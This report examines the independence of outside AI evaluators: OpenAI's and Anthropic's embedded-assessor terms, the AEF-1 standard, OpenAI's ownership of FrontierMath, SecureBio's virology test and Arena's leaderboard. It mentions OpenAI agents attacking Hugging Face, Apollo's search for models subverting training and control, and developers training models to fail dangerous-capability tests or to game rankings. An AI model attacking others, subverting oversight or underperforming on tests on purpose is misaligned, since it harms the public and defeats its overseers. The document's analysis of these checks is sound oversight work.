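Sam Altman promised on 12 September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. According to NPR, the promise followed revelations that OpenAI's AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic had already said it would set up such a programme.

Anthropic set out its terms in its October update on independent evaluators. It gave six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

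OpenAI followed in November with its four embedded assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own agreed scope. Depending on the work, assessors may see training data, source code, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the staff responsible for them. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication.

| | OpenAI, ordinary testing (2025) | OpenAI, embedded assessors (2026) | Anthropic, METR's embedded staff (2026) | Anthropic, other evaluators (2026) |
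|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Models meant for release, with deeper access where a test needs it | Selected models, records and staff, agreed with each assessor | Employee-like, for six people | Less than METR has |
| Who pays | OpenAI offers a fee, free use of its models or both; some testers decline | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI covers its computing; METR charges no fees; unclear for Apollo and Goodfire | METR charges no fee but uses free tokens | Anthropic pays Accenture; unclear for others |
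| Publication | OpenAI reviews and approves | Assessors publish their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay | No veto; narrow redactions | More limited rights |

On paper, METR has better terms at Anthropic than anyone has at OpenAI. But "narrow" describes the permitted reasons for a redaction, which can still remove a lot of text, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed. (METR had started that work before Anthropic announced these terms.)

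A delay before publication is normal in computer security, where a company needs time to repair a hole before criminals read about it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI's seven principles for assessors also include time to fix findings before publication. This makes sense for a way round a safeguard, but less for a finding about past conduct, such as a week in which nobody monitored a model. Criminals can't exploit a lapse that is already over, so the delay mainly lets the company announce the repair along with the fault.

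Delaying publication can also give an assessor that sells repairs a commercial advantage. Until the flaw is published, only the developer and the assessor know about it, so the assessor can offer its product before competitors know a repair is needed.

OpenAI also has protocols on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period can help with conflicts like the one METR reported, in which a member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic. An evaluator who can't join the company for some time has less to gain from pleasing it. But the rule restrains individuals, and their organisation may still want another contract.

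The developer can also decide who is too conflicted to take part. OpenAI had to approve each member of Transluce's team and could screen them for conflicts of interest as well as security. A company that screens its own assessors will readily notice ties to its rivals, but it has much less reason to worry about an assessor who hopes to work for it.

### Apollo's pilot, term by term

The best-documented of OpenAI's new agreements is the one with Apollo, which provides for six evaluators to work inside the company for four months. They are looking for "subversion", meaning attempts by a model to undermine the ways its developers train and control it. Mowshowitz quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

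- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests and red-teaming do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it while OpenAI used them internally.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Apollo will publish one report on training and a second on the other three claims. Each will give its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess.

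OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are better than the ones METR had in June, when OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. But the ban on removing unfavourable findings would be hard to enforce, because embarrassing evidence about an unreleased model is nearly always confidential too, and OpenAI could usually cite confidentiality instead.

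The rules about information from employees are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two days during a training run. Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can ask OpenAI for an attestation, a formal statement confirming the fact, or it can establish the fact independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

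A decent argument for this arrangement is that the engineer may have misunderstood what happened, and that OpenAI would be answerable for an attestation in a way that it isn't for a remark over lunch. But without an attestation, Apollo can confirm the story only if it can see the logs. If they are outside the agreed scope, the public learns only that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

An engineer who isn't on OpenAI's approved list has even less chance of being heard, because if one approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask, but not a nervous employee who wants to raise a concern privately. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, which gives employees some reason to be nervous. One of the three, Tomek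 Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI has said it dismissed the researchers over the handling of sensitive information, which they dispute.

Apollo Research's most valuable right may be to describe the conditions and limits of its own work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency". Under the 2025 sample clauses, even the contract's terms were secret.

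Apollo used the right within three weeks. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo might still be able to say something about the first claim for that part of that model. But it could say almost nothing about how models behave in internal use, and the second report would contain little.

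The published terms don't settle who is right. OpenAI specified in some detail what Apollo would see in the first stage, including selected models, relevant training data and records of changes to the training. People could reasonably disagree about what "selected" and "relevant" cover, and OpenAI, which owns the data, decides what they mean.

Apollo had already said that the pilot fell short of Apollo's own standards. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and that evaluators need the same access as employees. A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if developers gave their findings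 little weight. Apollo then accepted weaker terms and called the result a pilot "towards" embedded evaluations.

This episode counts against the simplest worry about repeat business, which is that an evaluator won't criticise a regular customer. Apollo does most of its assessments for OpenAI, yet it criticised OpenAI publicly with most of the pilot still to run. But complaining about access is easier than publishing a damaging conclusion. It also prepares readers for an inconclusive report, which would not harm Apollo as a company that sells a monitor.

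### Transluce's unpaid six weeks

Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave and builds tools for doing so. It takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. Transluce's staff are reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (cheating to earn a better score).

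Starting in early December, they have six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and tests, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are its written arguments that a system is safe. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

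Transluce controls its own report but can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious restriction because, as Apollo argues, some of the worst risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, long before release. A model that OpenAI considered too dangerous to sell would stay out of the public report for as long as OpenAI kept it in-house.

The full, unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so OpenAI's staff have a reason to be careful about what they remove. Transluce can raise concerns with the committee directly. It can also take disputes about access or redactions there after trying its contact at OpenAI and the company's executives. The committee's chair is Zico Kolter of Gray Swan, so it would be better if another member heard disputes between OpenAI and its assessors.

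Transluce refuses a fee, but it still has an interest in keeping OpenAI's goodwill. The two intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but haven't settled the details. The six weeks end in mid-January, so Transluce may be negotiating the larger project with OpenAI while it writes up the smaller one and discusses redactions. OpenAI could remove some of this pressure by agreeing on the terms of the follow-up before it sees the report.

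### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Transluce said in its announcement that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, was more critical, telling NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the assessors could read the Slack messages OpenAI's staff send one another. Old messages can show what worried staff at the time, including things an evaluator might not think to ask about in an interview.

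Korbak's criticism is more directly about independence. He argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors have the access of employees "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". An assessor with a fixed assignment can report honestly on everything it sees and still miss the main problem because the developer left it out of the assignment. Korbak called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Mowshowitz also thinks the pilot breaks the promise, but he welcomes the pilot because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI has presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible.

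OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen for the safety claims that matter most. A spokesperson told NPR that OpenAI expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that no standards for embedded evaluations currently existed.

The industry had not agreed on any standards, but evaluators had published a general standard eleven months earlier and set out minimum conditions for embedding two months earlier.

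### The letter of 18 September

Those conditions appeared in an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people had signed it when the Forum published it, and over 200 had signed later, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Apollo board member Daniel Kokotajlo, and people from METR and Transluce. All signed in a personal capacity, so the letter doesn't bind their employers.

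Under its condition on independence, no frontier AI company should own or govern an organisation that embeds evaluators. The organisation should also keep full editorial control, disclose and mitigate its conflicts of interest, have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier companies, and accept no payment or reward that depends on its findings.

The word "other" exempts the evaluation contract itself, so the signatories accept developers paying for evaluations but object to the same organisation selling the developer something else. Their position is close to the ban Kalkar and colleagues proposed on evaluators selling repairs to the developers they test. "Significant" is harder to apply. A $500,000 software licence might pay several salaries at a small evaluator, whose judgement is the one at risk, but would be trivial to OpenAI.

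On transparency, the signatories would allow only time-limited redactions that protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety. Transluce's agreement is looser, because it lets OpenAI request the removal of intellectual property "and other non-public information", which could cover nearly everything an embedded assessor learns. The signatories also call for access equal to that of a company's own highly privileged employees, which OpenAI's pilots don't provide. OpenAI does better on the letter's condition that a company should embed several organisations with different expertise.

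The signatories also want protection from retaliation, including funding that continues after an unflattering report. METR and Transluce have this in part because they rely on other funding sources. Apollo and Goodfire would need something more, such as a fund that several developers pay into or a multiyear contract.

### AEF-1 and its loopholes

The Forum published AEF-1, its more detailed standard, on 4 December 2025. It sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. Transluce, which founded and chairs the Forum, will document its OpenAI pilot under AEF-1, and METR used the standard for its May report on risks at four developers. Both therefore report on their independence under rules their own group wrote.

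Two provisions of AEF-1 matter most for conflicts of interest. Under the first, the evaluator confirms that the developer it is evaluating "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". Under the second, it confirms that it has clearly disclosed "potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and answers more specific questions about matters such as shareholdings and employment. An evaluator can therefore accept a fee and still count as independent under AEF-1, provided the fee doesn't amount to control. That is hard to judge when one developer provides most of an evaluator's work.

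*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is the most detailed attack on the standard so far, and uses an invented family as its example. A man leaves the AI company that he and his sister founded and gives her his shares. He starts an evaluator with money from a charity run by their father, who also invests in the company. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary, with new shares to replace the old ones. He also fears that the company won't invite him to evaluate it again if his report is unfavourable. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

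#### Recent jobs and job offers

One question on the checklist is whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left the developer last month, or who will join it next month, can truthfully answer no. METR answered no in its November assessment of Anthropic, although one team member had discussed a job there. Bak-Coleman also points to Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and worked on the May report, which covered OpenAI. Cunningham's former job does not appear in that report's checklist. Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuading people and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's GPT-4o.

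Scientific journals limit how far back an author's interests count. *PNAS*, for example, counts those from the 48 months before a paper is submitted. In December 2026, the same window would reach back to December 2022, before Apollo launched or METR became a separate organisation, so it would cover the previous jobs of a large share of their staff. Evaluators could manage a rule that required staff to disclose those jobs, but if the Forum used the window to exclude people, evaluators would lose many of those who know how a developer works.

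METR's case also weakens the objection, because METR disclosed the job talks in the same assessment. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts surely covers such talks, even if the checklist omits them. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it, and METR evidently didn't think to list Cunningham's previous job. Adding one question, with a date range, would fix this with little extra work.

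#### Control by a competitor

The rule on control covers only the developer under evaluation, so OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or vice versa, without breaking the rule. The evaluator would have to disclose that a competitor owns shares in it, but could still call its work independent.

Bak-Coleman uses Goodfire as the example because Anthropic invested in it in 2025 and it now assesses OpenAI, but concedes that nothing public shows Anthropic has any control over it. American cardiology societies have a rule that would suit this case. Members of their treatment guideline panels who have ties to the maker of a competing drug or device may join the discussion but can't vote on the affected recommendations. Under a similar rule, Goodfire could give its evidence to OpenAI's other assessors and leave the conclusions to them.

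The September letter is stricter than AEF-1 on this point. It rules out ownership or governance by "frontier AI companies" in general, so control by a rival of the company being evaluated would also disqualify an evaluator. The Forum could bring AEF-1 into line by adopting the wording of its own letter.

#### Donors and future access

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A rule about shareholdings doesn't suit non-profits, which have no shareholders. Goodfire would have to disclose even a small stake held by Anthropic, but METR would not have to disclose that a donor who gave it millions also owned part of Anthropic. That donor would have far more influence over the evaluator's budget.

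In the earlier post, Bak-Coleman expected defenders to answer that some of these billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. That would remove most of the personal motive, because the donor could no longer spend the gains. Some institutional motive would remain, because a foundation that holds shares in an AI company can give away more, including to evaluators, when the share price rises.

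The last objection is that AEF-1 can't deal with the pressure that an evaluator's need for future access puts on its present findings. Every evaluator that wants to examine another unreleased model has this conflict, so disclosing it wouldn't help a reader tell which evaluators would give in to it. A developer could reduce the pressure by granting access for several years at a time, and a government could remove it by legally requiring developers to grant access.

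The nearest thing to a reply from the Forum came before these objections, when people involved in the project contacted Bak-Coleman after the first post and pointed to AEF-1 as evidence that they took independence seriously. Bak-Coleman read its 19 pages and found 39 references, nearly all about AI and around a third to the authors' own work, and no engagement with the large literature on conflicts of interest. The conflict-of-interest rule that most medical journals follow is about a page long. The comparison is a little unfair, because AEF-1 sets conditions for the whole evaluation, not only for conflicts, but it suggests that the Forum could have borrowed more from fields that have dealt with these problems for decades.

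### Do OpenAI's four assessors pass?

None of the four clearly breaks the letter's rule on contingent payment. OpenAI says it never makes payment depend on results, and METR and Transluce take no fee. The four differ more in how well they meet the rules on ownership and other business.

METR comes closest to clearly meeting the standard, since it charges no fees and has nothing to sell to OpenAI. The remaining doubt is about the free tokens it receives, though these look more like a gift than commercial business.

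Transluce probably passes as well. Its statement about payment covers only "this pilot", which leaves open whether OpenAI pays it for anything else. Transluce lists one product, Docent, for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and describes its tools as open and accessible. It could settle the matter by confirming that no frontier developer pays it for work.

Apollo is the hardest case because the answer depends on what counts as "other" business. Besides the pilot, it has tested many of OpenAI's models before release and helped repair the monitoring feature of OpenAI's coding agent. If the letter allows all evaluation work, the pre-release tests don't matter, but the help with repairs might. The public record does not show whether OpenAI paid for that help or uses Watcher.

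Apollo is also OpenAI's customer, because Watcher Live uses an OpenAI model by default for its first screening. If one trillion of the tokens that customers run through Watcher each month went to that model at $0.10 per million (an invented price), the bill would be $100,000 a month. That revenue would matter little to OpenAI, but a price increase or loss of access would affect Apollo. The letter's wording covers both buying from and selling to any frontier company, so Apollo's purchases from Anthropic and its paid work for Anthropic would also count.

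Goodfire has the weakest case for passing, because its assignment depends on its own commercial platform. If OpenAI pays for the platform, it is hard to separate the assessment from the product sale, and "other" business means almost nothing. Anthropic's investment is probably too small to count as ownership, but its size isn't public. The letter also doesn't cover an offer to buy the evaluator, such as the one OpenAI reportedly explored in the summer, because talks that end without a sale create neither ownership nor commercial business.

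## Licensing tests and rankings: FrontierMath, the Virology Capabilities Test and Arena

An evaluator can also earn money by licensing its tests, which doesn't require it to judge anyone. The customer buys the right to use questions, data, software or a detailed breakdown of results, and draws its own conclusions. Once the test exists, another licence costs the evaluator very little, whereas each embedded assessment takes more staff time.

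A licence can forbid the customer from training a model on the questions, sharing them, or publishing scores without permission. The ban on training matters most, because a model trained on the answers can repeat them. Suppose a model can solve 25% of a test's problems, and its developer trains it on a fifth of the test's problems, solutions included. If the model then gets all of those right, its score rises to 20% + (80% × 25%) = 40%, although it is no better at mathematics.

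A test is therefore valuable only while it stays secret, and every licence adds to the risk of a leak. If each licensee has a 5% chance of leaking the questions in a given year (an invented figure), an evaluator with ten licensees has a 40% chance of at least one leak that year, which would spoil the test for all ten. An evaluator with a single customer can keep the test secret more easily, but that customer then has a lot of power over the test.

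### OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI reported that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support for the benchmark at about the same time, but did not say until later that winter that OpenAI owned the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and had access to the questions and solutions, except the solutions to a planned "holdout" set of 50, which Epoch would keep to itself. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI, the developer, owned the test and Epoch, the evaluator, had permission to use it, which is the reverse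 of an ordinary licence. Google and Anthropic could see how their models scored but couldn't study the problems as OpenAI could.

Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who was paying, although the contract allowed Epoch to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu accepting that Epoch "should have pushed harder" to be open about the partnership, particularly with the mathematicians.

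OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems, according to Epoch's reply in the LessWrong thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. A developer can also exploit a test without training on it, by running several versions of a model on the problems and keeping the one that does best. OpenAI denied using FrontierMath to guide o3's development, and it had only had the problems for a few months. There is no evidence that it cheated, but outsiders had to trust its denial, which an independent test is supposed to make unnecessary.

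The holdout set could not settle the matter either. In the same reply, Epoch described the set as a way to verify a model's abilities independently, but *bruce's Shortform*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that it did not exist yet. Epoch confirmed in its clarification that it was still finalising the set's 50 problems.

Even a finished holdout set of 50 problems can detect only fairly blatant cheating. If a model's true success rate is 25%, its score on 50 problems will typically fall between 13% and 37%. Its score on the other 250 would have to be about 13 points higher than on the holdout before luck became an unlikely explanation, so a developer that had gained ten points unfairly would probably not be caught. OpenAI was also going to receive the 50 questions, and it had the money to pay mathematicians to solve them. But that would be deliberate fraud, which is much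 harder to excuse than careless use of material it already had.

Epoch contacted the contributors individually. It promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to publish this information from the start. These are improvements, but they only concern disclosure. Epoch did not promise to stop developers from owning the tests it uses to evaluate them, and OpenAI had by then commissioned another set of harder problems.

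This second commission shows how the seller of a test can gain from its customer's success. A high score draws attention to the benchmark but also makes it less useful, because a test that models can mostly solve no longer separates the good ones from the best. The developer then needs a harder test, and the obvious supplier is whoever made the last one. The evaluator therefore has a reason to be less strict about how the customer achieved its high score, even if it has no need to bias the scoring.

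### A virology test that developers must not learn from

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the Virology Capabilities Test with the Center for AI Safety. The test has 322 questions about what to do when laboratory work with viruses goes wrong. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that such work often depends on interpreting ambiguous images and on knowledge that people pick up from colleagues, which ordinary exam questions miss. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts on the questions they had answered.

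The same advice can help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. A leak of the questions and answers would spoil the test and might also help a criminal. A developer that trained on them could make its model more dangerous.

A developer wants a high score on FrontierMath, but a low score on a test of dangerous knowledge makes a model easier to release. If the developer knew the virology questions, it could train the model to fail or refuse them while keeping the rest of its knowledge. An evaluator with secret questions can detect this too, because the model would do worse on the questions the developer knew than on the secret ones.

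SecureBio has published the terms that apply to all its assessments of AI models. It never shares its holdout questions with anyone, and it regularly compares models' scores on those questions with their scores on the rest. It doesn't give companies the solutions to its other private questions, and companies may not train on any part of a test. They receive only overall scores, so they can't tell which questions their model got wrong. SecureBio also adds canary strings, distinctive text that helps it detect leaked questions.

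These terms protect the test but make the results less useful to the customer. A developer that learns only that its model scored 44% doesn't know whether the problem lies in growing viruses, reading images or something else, so it has little idea which safeguards to strengthen. It would probably pay more for a question-by-question report. SecureBio gives up that extra revenue, which makes its rules more convincing.

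SecureBio asks some companies to cover the costs of an assessment and takes no money from others. It discloses which arrangement applied in its public reports, and never accepts a fee that depends on the result. Its published terms don't include a separate price for the virology test, so a developer may be paying for SecureBio's time and getting the use of the questions at no extra charge.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says in *Latest from the FMF* that it supported the development of the Virology Capabilities Test through a grant programme, the AI Safety Fund. This makes the developers' own trade body one of the few funders of outside evaluation. The arrangement is less troubling than OpenAI's ownership of FrontierMath, because SecureBio's terms keep the answers from the companies regardless of what their trade body has funded.

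Governments also pay. SecureBio (2026) announced that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it, as part of a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI, to provide biological tests over three years, including existing ones such as the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio had already received an award from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A regulator makes a good licensee because it has no model to train and gains nothing from a flattering score. Its payments also make SecureBio less dependent on developers.

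### Arena's free votes and paying customers

Arena makes far more money than Epoch's or SecureBio's tests are ever likely to make. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. A visitor to its website types a request, two anonymous AI models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into a public ranking that developers like to cite when they release a model.

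LMArena began selling evaluations in September 2025. Developers and other businesses get detailed analysis of how visitors judged their models, samples of the underlying feedback and guaranteed delivery times. The company's press release *LMArena Raises $150 Million* names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the organisations it works with, and says its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was over $30m in December 2025. By June 2026 the figure had passed $100m, according to *$100M in eight months* by Angelopoulos, the company's chief executive. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this revenue to the paid evaluation service.

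Investors valued Arena at $1.7bn in January 2026, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), and at $3.1bn in October, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Arena does not pay visitors for the data they supply. Its *FAQ* says that Arena may share their conversations with developers in private evaluations, after removing identifying information. Most visitors probably consider this a fair exchange for free use of expensive models.

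Arena promises to rank every public model by the same method, regardless of Arena's own commercial interests. Selling a higher rank outright would also be difficult, because visitors vote before they learn the models' names, and Arena has published its ranking code and part of its data. A developer can more plausibly gain an advantage by testing many versions of a model on Arena or by getting more of Arena's data than its rivals get.

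### Twenty-seven private models

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated both possibilities. They combined several sources covering 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected 5,800 randomly sampled contests from the website and used these to count how many anonymous models each developer was testing.

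Arena let developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they released. Researchers call this a "best-of-N strategy" and argue that it inflates scores, because every score depends partly on chance and the developer keeps the highest. They found that Meta had 27 private versions on Arena in the run-up to the release of its Llama 4 models, plus 16 more on Arena's separate ranking for images. Google had ten and the start-up Reka had one. They found none from academic laboratories.

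To find out how much this could matter, they entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena's scores come from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that uses the difference between two ratings to estimate how often one competitor beats the other. On Arena's scale, a model that is *d* points ahead should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its contests, leaving ties aside. The gaps in the dispute then look like this:

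| Source of the gap | Points | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 private tests, as estimated by Arena | 11 | 51.6% |
| Two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B | 17 | 52.4% |
| Two versions of Aya-Vision-32B | 38 | 55.4% |
| Best of 20 versions, simulated by Singh and colleagues | about 50 | 57.1% |
| Best of 10 versions, simulated by Singh and colleagues | about 100 | 64.0% |

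The last two rows can't both be right, because testing more versions should produce a larger gain. Singh and colleagues give both figures in the same paper, and neither is a reliable estimate of Meta's gain.

The experiment with identical copies is more informative. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points, so its standard deviation was about 10. If a developer entered 27 identical models under those conditions, the luckiest would on average score about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead corresponds to winning only 53% of contests, a difference a visitor would never notice. But developers' marketing departments care a lot about rank, and 20 points can move a model up several places when four models are within 17 points of each other.

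The researchers also found large differences in access to data. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training material from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions designed to resemble Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little.

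Many of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticised and had submitted its own models to Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study because they suspected Arena was showing Cohere's model to too few visitors. Their conflict of interest is a good reason to check the numbers, but Arena confirmed most of the practices they described when it replied to the study.

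### How Arena replied

Arena answered that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as it had capacity for, and that large companies built more models. It said it had helped Cohere itself test nine unreleased models in 2025, including image models, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Four of Cohere's private entries were part of the researchers' own experiment. Arena also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

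Arena makes the stronger case about how large an advantage luck can give. It objected that the simulated gains depended on how much variation the researchers had assumed between versions, and that the two identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. It also pointed out that new votes dilute a lucky start. If a model gains 20 points by luck in its first 1,000 votes and then collects 3,000 more, only about 5 points of the advantage remain.

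Arena's objection to the training experiment is less convincing. Arena noted that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge in place of human voters. Singh and colleagues report a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the live ranking, but this may not hold for models trained on Arena's data. The experiment makes it likely that training on this data would help a model in the live ranking, though it doesn't prove that the model would gain as much there as on ArenaHard.

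Some of the disagreement was only about definitions. Arena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own as 40.9%. Singh and colleagues had counted open-weight models separately from fully open-source ones, and the two shares add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Software developer Simon Willison thought Arena's first response had missed the main point, which was that a company could still submit dozens of models and quietly drop all but the best. He said this encouraged companies to game the ranking and hid useful information about how their other attempts had done. Arena regards this selection as a benefit because it helps developers find and release their best model.

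Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in Arena's public ranking that it had customised to please human voters, rather than the version people could download. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the downloadable version to the ranking. A company can evidently tune a model to win votes without releasing that model to the public.

### When practice runs are for sale

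Singh and colleagues published their study in April 2025, five months before Arena launched its first commercial product, so payment can't explain what they found. Arena had other reasons to accommodate large developers, whose new models brought visitors to the site. It has since built a business on private evaluation, so reforms that would once have been only inconvenient could now cost it money.

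The researchers wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those from private tests, and suggested limiting each developer to about three private versions at a time. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, includes neither reform. Developers can still test several anonymous versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before the test is complete. Arena does now mark a newly released model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which corrects fairly well for lucky scores. It also publishes a list of the models it has retired.

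Publishing every private score would make the service much less attractive to a developer with a disappointing model. Limiting how many versions a developer can test could also reduce Arena's revenue. If Arena charged for each version, a customer testing 27 would pay nine times as much as a customer testing three.

Paid testing could also affect developers that don't buy it. Under the 2026 policy, at least 20% of contests must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model. Arena allows private testing "subject to our system's constraints", and when it has too few visitors, it presumably serves a customer with a guaranteed delivery date before a university laboratory without one. Arena has promised flexible prices for non-profits and makers of open-weight models, which should help them if they know what to ask for.

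Developers also get data they can use to improve their models. An earlier LMArena policy limited the shared sample to 20% of the votes. The 2026 policy gives no percentage and says that Arena shares conversation data from tests of unreleased models to help developers improve them. A customer can buy an evaluation, train its model on the data, and buy another evaluation to see whether the training worked. Arena earns money at each step without altering any votes. If the model rises in the public ranking, the customer has a good reason to keep paying, and Arena has a success to show the next customer.

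Arena can reasonably argue that learning from users differs from memorising the solutions to a maths test, because new visitors keep bringing new requests, and a model that has learned to satisfy them may really be more useful. This argument is good when visitors can judge the answers, as with a recipe or a holiday plan, but weaker when a confident, agreeable answer can win a vote despite being wrong. A developer that trains on those votes may teach its model to sound right even when it is wrong.

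The difference became more important for safety in October 2026, when Arena released an Alignment Index meant to measure how AI deviates from human values in real use. If customers can also buy detailed data behind the index, they could train their models to score well on it without fixing the underlying behaviour. Arena could guard against this by withholding some conversations from all customers and checking whether models do worse on those, much as SecureBio does with its holdout questions. But SecureBio's other precaution, giving developers only a summary score, would cost Arena revenue because its customers pay for the details.

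## Certificates, insurance and state-licensed verifiers

Arena's customers pay for detail, but a business choosing an AI agent often just wants to know whether it is safe to use. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sells certificates that an agent is safe, and insurance that pays out if the certificate was wrong.

### One firm for the standard, the audit and the policy

AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15m from investors led by Nat Friedman's fund, NFDG. The other backers included Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and the database company MongoDB (Fortune, 2025). AIUC called its funding the largest seed round in insurance history, according to *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round* (Gallin, 2025).

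AIUC-1 is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's (AIUC's) standard for deploying AI agents safely. A newsletter profile, *Why You Should Join The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, describes three products: the standard, which AIUC developed with outside institutions; audits and red-teaming against it; and insurance that depends on the audit results. The profile compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2, a type of report on a supplier's security controls that made it easier to sell cloud software to large companies.

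ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, has the AIUC-1 certificate and the insurance. Its platform runs more than three million agents for customer support, sales and scheduling, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Co-founder Mati Staniszewski said the certificate gives the company's partners "the security framework and AI insurance coverage they need". ElevenLabs is therefore AIUC's customer, but the people who rely on the certificate are mostly ElevenLabs' own customers.

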